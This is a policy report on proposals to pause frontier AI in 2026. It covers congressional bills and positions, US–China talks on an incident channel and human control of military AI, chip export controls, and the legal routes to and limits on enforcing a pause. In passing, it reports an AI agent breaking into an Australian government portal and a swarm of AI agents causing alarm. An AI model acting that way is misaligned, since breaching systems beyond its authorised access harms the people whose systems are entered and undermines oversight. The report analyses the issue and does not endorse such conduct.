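Warner did not support a pause either. Earlier in the year he had introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up tests of frontier models before release. In a speech prepared for July 21, quoted in IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, he warned that AI's effects could be "catastrophic" but added that "we're not putting this genie back in the bottle".

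### Congressional leaders in September

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a pause more clearly than any other congressional leader. On September 15, he told reporters that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China. He thought warnings about human extinction were overstated. But he did not object to companies choosing to slow down, saying, "If they want to slow it down, they should." David Sacks had told Anthropic much the same thing two days earlier.

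Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, did not call for a pause. He cited Lori Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and disclosure, as an example of what his party was doing. Trahan thought the bill should "just be the start".

In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on what he considered the right approach, but was unsure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a hoax, but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then put into law.

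Roll Call, which collected most of these remarks, reported that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but neither party had united behind one. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut".

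### The midterms and a narrower ban

Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, but mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result is weak evidence that voters want a pause.

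The new majority will still matter because it decides which bills get hearings and votes. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, and Johnson will no longer be Speaker. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But bills that have not passed by early January will expire, so Sanders, Hawley and the others will have to reintroduce theirs.

Casar had already called for a narrower restriction in early November, when he posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Reason reports that on the podcast *Machine Gods*, he called a "skinny bill" against it "a really important priority" and thought it might attract some Republicans. He wanted the restriction to last until people had better control of the situation, which would make it a pause.

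That could slow AI development more than a halt to large training runs. Lifland had estimated that a six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days if research continued. But inspectors can find a large cluster of chips far more easily than they can tell who or what designed an experiment.

Casar would also need to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions only once and does not define. When the podcast's host asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to that bill, whose closest provision bans any model with the capacity to automate AI research. A skinny bill with the same wording would, like the September bill, cover models already in use. It could avoid this problem by restricting what companies do, for example by requiring people to approve each major change to a new model.

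In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Only a president can declare a national emergency with legal effect, so the phrase was a political appeal.

### The votes a bill would need

A bill needs 218 votes in the House if all 435 members vote, and usually 60 in the Senate to end debate. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

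Democrats and the independents who vote with them held 47 Senate seats before the midterms. On their own, they would have had to gain 13 seats to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate, and 20 to reach the 67 needed in the Senate to override a veto. Republicans, who held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, needed seven votes from the other side to end debate and 14 to override. Transformer described strong AI legislation as much more likely after the midterms but still dependent on Trump's signature, which implies that Democrats cannot override him alone.

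Trump has promised never to stifle AI, so supporters of a mandatory pause will probably need 67 senators to override a veto. A bill like the Sanders–Casar ban is very unlikely to win enough Republicans to reach that number, and it might not keep every Democrat. Testing and kill-switch bills have better prospects because they already have Republican sponsors. Trump is also less certain to veto them, since his administration tests frontier models and blocked two of them in June.

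### Where members stood

| Member | Limit supported or opposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) | Supports a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on models trained with 10^25 operations or more, and a halt to data-centre construction | Bills, speeches |
| Greg Casar (D-Texas) | Supports the same ban and pause, plus a separate ban on recursive self-improvement | Bill; interview and post for the separate ban |
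| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D-N.Y.) | Supports a halt to data-centre construction | Bill |
| Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | Support compulsory testing above 10^26 operations, with no limit on training | Bill |
| Mark Warner (D-Va.) | Supports testing before release | Bills |
| John Kennedy (R-La.) | Supports an emergency "kill switch" | Bill |
| Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | Support a "kill switch" and federal power to order shutdowns | Bill |
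| Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) | Support audits and disclosure, with no limit on training | Bill |
| Ted Cruz (R-Texas), John Thune (R-S.D.) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) | Negotiated a federal power to block unsafe releases; Cruz stopped Warner's bill | Unfinished bill; objection |
| Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.) | Supports strong federal standards and independent testing | Floor speech |
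| Ro Khanna (D-Calif.) | Supports an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards | Statement |
| Thom Tillis (R-N.C.) | Supports industry-led rules that Congress could partly make law | Remarks |
| Mike Johnson (R-La.) | Opposes a moratorium; accepts voluntary slowdowns | Remarks |

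## Talks with China and the refusal of global rules, 2026

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the November meeting, Trump and his treasury secretary said that both leaders wanted minimum "guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions. None of the published outcomes limits the AI that either country may train. Trump continued to reject a slowdown and international regulation, while his administration used export controls to limit China's access to AI chips.

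### Beijing in May

Trump arrived in Beijing hoping for agreements on several subjects, including AI, but few details of any deals were available hours after the summit ended on May 15, according to AFP's *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi, but details scarce* (2026). The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, aircraft and beef, but does not mention AI. It announces a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", a category that presumably excludes advanced AI chips.

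Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, concluded that the summit had brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue." According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on July 21 that the two governments were planning AI talks. Trump and Xi may therefore have agreed informally in May to discuss AI, but the White House did not list such an agreement as an achievement.

### The September agreement

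American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. The United States proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

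The summit lasted from September 23 to 25. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last day. China's State Council followed the next day with a nearly identical passage on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

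The White House and Chinese texts differ in two small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "Super Intelligence", but the Chinese text still used "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's term, according to the headline of CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

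An exchange of views does not oblige either government to do or stop anything, and neither did the Biden administration's 2024 talks in Geneva. The 2026 agreement went further by scheduling another round of talks and adding the incident channel. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The article reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

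### What the incident channel could do

Commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt call from Washington could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent did break into an Australian government portal, and Australia did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

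The White House did not define what counts as an incident under the agreement (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Under a threshold based on national security, the United States might not have had to report the swarm of AI agents that alarmed Dario Amodei, because the swarm did so little damage.

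The channel would also depend on each government reporting its own side's accidents, and companies may be slow to tell officials about them. It could still be useful in an emergency, when both sides want to avoid a conflict. It would be far less useful for checking a pause, because a government that was cheating would have no reason to report it.

### Whether a pause was on the agenda

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's agenda in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on November 10. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to:

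- exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release;
- keep human judgment in command of the technology;
- set up a direct channel so that each could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

He did not mention a pause, a cap or pacing. The official texts from September do not mention them either, and there is no public evidence that either government proposed any of these at the three summits. Trump and Xi may have discussed the idea in private, but neither announced it.

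Sharing test methods, the first item on Bessent's list, could still make a later agreement easier, because two countries that wanted to stop at a dangerous level of capability would first need to agree on how to measure it. But companies can adopt better tests and still train their next models at full speed, as they did after making voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023.

Neither government showed much sympathy for a slowdown before the September summit. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.

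### Whether the dialogue met in November

It is unclear whether the promised round took place. On November 10, Bessent described what it would cover as work the two sides still expected to do. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen nine days later, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not describe a session of the dialogue or any results from one.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour and also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran, so they cannot have done much of the technical work on Bessent's list. The White House could argue that the leaders' conversation still met the deadline, since it had promised only an "exchange", but that would be a generous reading.

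China wanted the talks to continue. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on September 28 that dialogue with the United States was integral to a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen: guardrails and military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. He acknowledged that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). NPR reported talk of "joint guardrails" at a press conference the next day.

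Each country could adopt "minimum" guardrails of its own without telling the other how they worked, but "joint" guardrails would require a common standard and probably a way for each side to check whether the other was meeting it.

China's published account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint decision, and does not mention guardrails. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry's account also says Trump called for cooperation on "Super Intelligence", but describes no agreed safety mechanism.

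Bessent announced a more concrete result in a CNBC interview on November 20, after he returned from China. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him saying that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

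These descriptions would allow different things. If a commander orders a drone attack and the drones then choose their own targets, the operation satisfies the last description because a human launched it, but it may break the first because AI made the later decisions alone. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

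The statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding also covers conventional operations, but the evidence for it is weaker. The White House published the Lima statement in its official record of the meeting, whereas the details from Shenzhen come from a cabinet member's television interview, and Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control.

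| Outcome | American account | Chinese account | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (September) | Next exchange "by November" | Next exchange "in November" | Whether that round took place |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | What counts as an incident |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump said both leaders favoured them | Xinhua does not mention them | What the guardrails would be |
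| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent said the leaders had agreed | Xinhua records only Xi's call for human control of AI | Which decisions it covers, and how anyone would check |

Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He could support both positions because a rule about who orders an attack does not slow the development of better AI. A pause would slow it, and so would have been harder to separate from competition.

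### Trump's refusal to use the brakes

On September 26, the day after the Washington summit ended, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Al Jazeera reported. He also said he would rather not cooperate while the country was ahead. His objection was blunter than JD Vance's in 2025, which applied only if China did not pause too. Trump's remark suggests that he might refuse even if China were willing to stop, because a mutual halt would prevent the United States from extending its lead.

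This view has a strategic rationale. The leading country may get better terms by waiting until its lead has grown, but it may also lose the lead, and with it the chance to lock in an advantage. The anonymous estimates that Reuters reported in December put Chinese models as little as 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the United States has little time to wait, though it would also have little margin for error in a deal that China might break.

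Trump repeated his opposition to regulation at the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, saying that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. He told NBC the same day that he favoured minimum guardrails. EconoTimes reports that he also acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. BigGo Finance reports that he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress AI.

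Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, tried to explain how the administration could reject global rules and still talk to China. According to Stan, he wrote on X after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He had taken much the same position at the UN Security Council a year earlier.

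Kratsios had also rejected global governance of AI in February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi. The United States still joined that summit's voluntary closing declaration, though it had refused to sign the one in Paris the year before. The administration seems to object more to rules that an outside body could enforce than to a general statement of aims.

China disagrees with the United States about where such rules should come from. Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and in July Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards. This dispute need not prevent a reciprocal pause, since China was also willing to hold bilateral talks. Bringing other countries into the pause later would be harder, since Washington opposes most of the institutions that could do it.

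Britain's "Manchester Compact" could run into this problem. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue the compact through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

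Stan reported in September that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. That request came before Burnham's proposal, but it suggests that Washington would resist a binding version. The content might be less controversial, since Bessent had put human command and incident alerts on the agenda with China, and the White House accord with AI companies requires outside auditors. Britain could probably get more American support for a voluntary compact on those subjects than for one with an enforcement body.

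### How far the position moved

The administration became more willing to discuss AI risk with China during 2026. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had not proposed such talks, and the White House's record of the May summit did not mention AI. By late September the two governments had a formal dialogue. Trump called the alarm over AI "a hoax" on September 14, but two months later he was speaking publicly about harmful elements and shared guardrails.

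His position on limits barely changed. He had already used the word "guardrails" before November, saying in Ireland on September 13, "We can put guardrails." He did not propose a guardrail that would delay a model, either in Ireland or in Shenzhen. The talks moved the United States closer to the Biden administration's policy of discussing risks with Beijing while trying to stay ahead, and went slightly further than that policy on incidents and military decisions.

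### Chip exports as a limit on China

The United States did restrict China's frontier AI development in this period, through export controls on advanced chips. These chips are necessary for large training runs, and a Chinese company that cannot get them must use slower chips, buy more of those or train smaller models. The controls therefore work somewhat like a compute cap, but China never accepted them and they do not apply to American companies.

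Trump changed this limit several times. In April 2025, his administration required licences for exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden's restrictions. In July, it said it would approve these sales. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

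The H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence in November 2026, according to Bessent, who called it Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. It has the same peak computing speed as the H100 but more memory, and 100,000 of them could reach Biden's reporting threshold in about a month. So the controls still allowed China to train very large models if the Commerce Department licensed enough chips, but kept Chinese companies from buying the ones that would do the work faster and more cheaply.

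Chinese companies were not taking full advantage of this. Bessent said they had ordered few H200s, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips and related technology. He thought China was probably many years behind in this technology. If he is right, China is accepting slower progress now to become less dependent on the United States later. Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more American restrictions would only speed up China's development of its own chips and related technology.

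On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls on chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Renting had let Chinese companies get around the export rules by training models on chips in third countries. Restricting China's total computing power therefore requires controls on remote access as well as on shipments.

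Security worries may have contributed to the decision. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it came during a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent had also publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but after the summit he played down the disagreement and said that officials were all following Trump's instructions.

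### Chip exports as a bargaining counter

Biden's officials had refused to negotiate over technology controls when they met Chinese officials in Geneva. The Trump administration was more flexible. When it allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Lutnick linked the decision to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed.

The two governments made a larger trade that autumn. China agreed to effectively end its export controls on rare earths and its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return, among other concessions, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms already on its blacklists. These deals show that Washington will relax technology controls in exchange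 for sufficient concessions, and China would probably ask it to do so again in negotiations over a reciprocal pause.

However, using the controls in trade talks makes them less useful for a deal on AI. Trump cannot offer China a concession in return for limits on training if he has already traded it for rare earths. Bargaining with a chip ban also requires a willingness to lift it, which would end its value as a security measure. The United States could not easily take back chips it had already sold, so if China bought a large number and then broke the agreement, it could train more powerful models than before.

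China's lack of interest in the H200 further weakens the US bargaining position. Offering more second-tier chips may not gain much from a government that wants its companies to use domestic ones. To win an important concession, Trump might have to offer Nvidia's best chips, on which Bessent said he had taken a "very firm line".

Trump and Xi did not resolve the chip dispute in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts were concerned the new restrictions would test the improved relationship. The leaders expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before a trade truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027. According to AsiaOne, the main decisions left for that meeting appeared to be about the truce and proposed tariff cuts.

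## Whether a president could lawfully promise and enforce a pause

A president could propose and agree to a mutual pause with China without a vote in Congress. Making American companies comply would be much harder, because no existing statute clearly lets the president stop a training run inside the United States. Congress could pass such a statute. In 1992 it passed a law that halted American nuclear tests but let them resume after a set date if another country tested.

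### Forms of promise

The Constitution describes only one kind of international agreement, the treaty, but presidents also use several others.

| Form | Votes needed | Binding under international law | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | None | No | By announcing it |
| Executive agreement made by the president alone | None | Yes | Usually by giving notice |
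| Executive agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes | Usually by giving notice, though any law that carries out the agreement stays in force until Congress repeals it |
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Yes | Usually by giving notice, in practice without another Senate vote |

The statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima was a political commitment. So was the 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Obama made that deal without Congress voting to approve it, and Trump left it in 2018.

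Congress has previously approved an agreement that resembled a reciprocal pause. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years, and both chambers passed a resolution approving the deal.

A treaty is the hardest kind of international commitment to make, but it is not much harder to leave than the others. In his first term, Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, according to *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a Congressional Research Service report. A president who wanted a six-month pause would gain little from seeking 67 Senate votes, because the pause would probably be over before the Senate voted and a political commitment can easily last six months under one president. A lasting cap would have to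 survive changes of president, so support in Congress would matter much more.

### The statute on arms agreements

One federal statute, 22 U.S.C. § 2573, restricts what a president may promise without Congress. It bars the government from using any act of Congress to commit the country to limiting its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or "further affirmative" legislation.

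It is uncertain whether this restriction could cover AI. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 35* defines arms control to include "armaments of all kinds" but does not define "armament". Opponents of a pause could point out that both Biden and Trump described frontier AI as vital to national security. However, the restriction applies to armaments "of the United States", and a private company's general-purpose model is hard to describe that way, even if soldiers use it. A model that the Pentagon trains to choose targets is much closer to a weapon.

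A president could probably avoid the statute's limits by leaving military systems out of the pause or by making only a political commitment, which is not legally binding. A president might also claim that the statute does not limit agreements made solely under the president's constitutional powers. Courts rarely settle such disputes, so members of Congress who objected would probably have to withhold funding or pass a law.

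### Why a promise does not bind companies

A president who promised China a pause would still need legal authority to impose it on companies such as OpenAI. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from the Constitution or Congress, and that he had neither. Even a treaty may not provide that authority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts carry out a treaty obligation that Congress had not turned into domestic law.

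Just Security applied the same principle to Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews, arguing that he could not lawfully have turned the reviews into a compulsory licensing system without a statute authorizing it.

To enforce a pause, a president would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined these laws in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* and concluded that they could not support a complete system for licensing frontier AI, though several could support parts of one.

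### Export controls

The Commerce Department's fastest tool comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it send a company a letter stating that a particular export needs a licence, effective immediately. Bullock and colleagues cite an August 2022 letter to Nvidia about selling certain chips to China and Russia. The department also used export controls in June 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the shutdown exposed an enormous power with no coherent legal framework.

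A similar order covering an unfinished model would still leave American staff free to train it. The department could also try to use a rule that requires Americans to get a licence before they support certain foreign military-intelligence work or the development of missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. "Support" includes any service that a person knows may assist those uses, but the department would struggle to show that an ordinary training run qualifies. Export controls could therefore disrupt a domestic run by excluding foreign staff, but they probably could not stop it.

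### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must come at least substantially from abroad. A president could use the act to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power, or perhaps to require an American developer to pass a safety test before selling subscriptions overseas. But the act exempts "informational materials", and Bullock and colleagues think it is unclear whether model weights fall under that exemption.

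The president would need a foreign connection to stop a domestic training run. Many AI companies have foreign investors, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so government lawyers could probably find one. Courts would probably doubt that Congress meant such a connection to give the president control of a whole American industry.

The Supreme Court made that argument riskier in February 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports did not include imposing tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block foreign transactions, which Congress granted expressly. But it showed that a majority of the justices will not read a major economic power into general words, even when the president has declared an emergency.

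An older law comes closer to giving the president a way to shut AI systems down. During a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Many computers might fit that description, but the law covers only devices that are also suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Some servers might also fall outside the law because they communicate through optical fibre. Bullock and colleagues write that no president has ever used the power, and they doubt that one would use it on AI.

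### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make companies report their training runs, also lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other business and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways the government could use these powers to limit training: allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or order other companies to put different work first. They call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump administration used it to restrict exports of scarce masks and gloves, but not their production.

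Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the Defense Production Act exists to secure supplies, not to restrict what people may make. Bullock and colleagues reject a similar objection to Biden's reporting rule, arguing that safety testing is part of manufacturing any sophisticated product. Their reply works for tests but not for a halt, since a company that stops training produces nothing. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense, but mainly to subsidise industries they favoured.

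The government could also use the act in a more conventional way, by buying computing time. A priority contract for a cluster of 100,000 chips would displace the company's own training. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, six months would cost nearly $900 million, and the government would need a similar contract for every other large cluster. It would need a genuine defense use for all the computing power it bought, or a court might see the contract as a disguised ban.

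Some of these powers may have lapsed. Lawfare reported that the act's latest extension ran through September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still directing money from the act to energy projects in October, but that does not prove that Congress had renewed the powers to compel companies. The president could use the allocation power to stop a training run only if Congress had renewed it, and even then the order would probably lose in court.

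### Federal contracts

The president has wide discretion over what the government buys. An executive order could require any company that sells AI to federal agencies to stop training above a set level. Bullock and colleagues note that courts have generally required only a reasonably close connection between such conditions and economical, efficient purchasing. But several courts were stricter in 2021 and 2022, when they blocked Biden's order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, and a pause has even less to do with efficient purchasing than that order did.

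A company could also give up its federal contracts and keep training. To deter this, the government could forbid its other contractors from doing business with the company. Bullock and colleagues call this approach novel and aggressive but think it would probably survive in court. Even if it did, the ban would only pressure the company to stop training, not make training illegal.

### If companies stop together

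A voluntary pause would avoid most of these problems, but it could violate antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

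The plaintiffs' main evidence was that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. That seems weak, because four executives can agree that slower progress would be good without agreeing to slow down. A signed promise to stop training for six months would be far better evidence. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The Justice Department could promise not to sue over a joint pause, but customers and state governments could still sue. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

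Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers better protection because it gives companies a defense against antitrust suits for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Bullock and colleagues list an agreement to pause, or to set a pace for larger training runs, among the section's possible uses. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Congress made this section permanent, so it remains available even if the rest of the act lapses.

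The obstacle in 2026 was political. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. As its title indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors.

### Constitutional challenges

If a president ordered a halt, companies would probably first argue that he lacked the authority. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to exercise a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. Congress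 could resolve this objection by passing a statute that clearly grants the authority.

The First Amendment's protection of speech would limit Congress as well as the president. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, particularly code that researchers write for one another to read. Mark and Scher think training algorithms probably qualify but model weights do not, because weights instruct a machine and no human can read them.

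If courts decided that training a model was a form of speech, a complete ban might count as a prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech in advance. The government can rarely justify one. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, the government did persuade a lower court to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The government's evidence on AI would be more speculative than its evidence on hydrogen bombs.

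A compute threshold would be easier to defend than a ban on particular research or model outputs. It limits how long a company may run its machines, regardless of the model's outputs, and courts are more lenient towards rules that do not depend on the content of speech. Mark and Scher consider licensing safer than an outright moratorium if the government sets clear standards, decides quickly and lets companies appeal to a court.

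Companies might also demand compensation for idle data centres under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. They would probably lose if the pause were short. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment.

### The nuclear-test moratorium of 1992

The next president could also easily cancel a pause that relied on executive powers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes this point about executive AI policy in general, and recommends legislation because it would bind later administrations. The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment is an example of a conditional halt in a statute. Its sponsors were Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and the Democrats James Exon of Nebraska and George Mitchell of Maine, the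 Senate majority leader.

The Soviet Union had announced a moratorium on its own nuclear tests in October 1991, and Russia continued it. In June 1992, the House voted 237–167 for a one-year American moratorium, which would have ended if the president certified that any former Soviet republic had tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters. The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell version became law that October and had three stages:

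- From October 1992 through June 1993, the United States could not test at all.
- From July 1993, it could carry out up to 15 tests, mainly to make its weapons safer, if the president first reported to Congress.
- After September 30, 1996, it could not test "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*. A foreign test would lift the ban.

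The law also required the president to plan for a worldwide test ban by the 1996 deadline. President Clinton extended the moratorium instead of using the 15 tests, and kept it in place after China tested in October 1993. Governments began signing a worldwide treaty on September 24, 1996, six days before the deadline. Tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 lifted the American statutory ban, but the United States did not test in response.

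President George H. W. Bush opposed the moratorium but signed it because it was part of the annual Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas. Supporters of an AI pause could try the same method. A president who would veto a separate pause bill might accept a pause included in a bill he needed, though both chambers would still have to pass it.

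The comparison has limits. Congress was stopping the government's own tests, so no company could claim that the law violated its free speech or took its property. Other countries can usually detect an underground nuclear explosion with seismometers, but a secret training run produces no such signal, so an AI law would have to specify who decides whether China has broken the deal. It would also have to specify whose training counts. The 1992 law allowed the United States to resume testing if any foreign state conducted a test. Under the same rule, one large training run in France could end a pause with China.

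### A six-month halt, worked through

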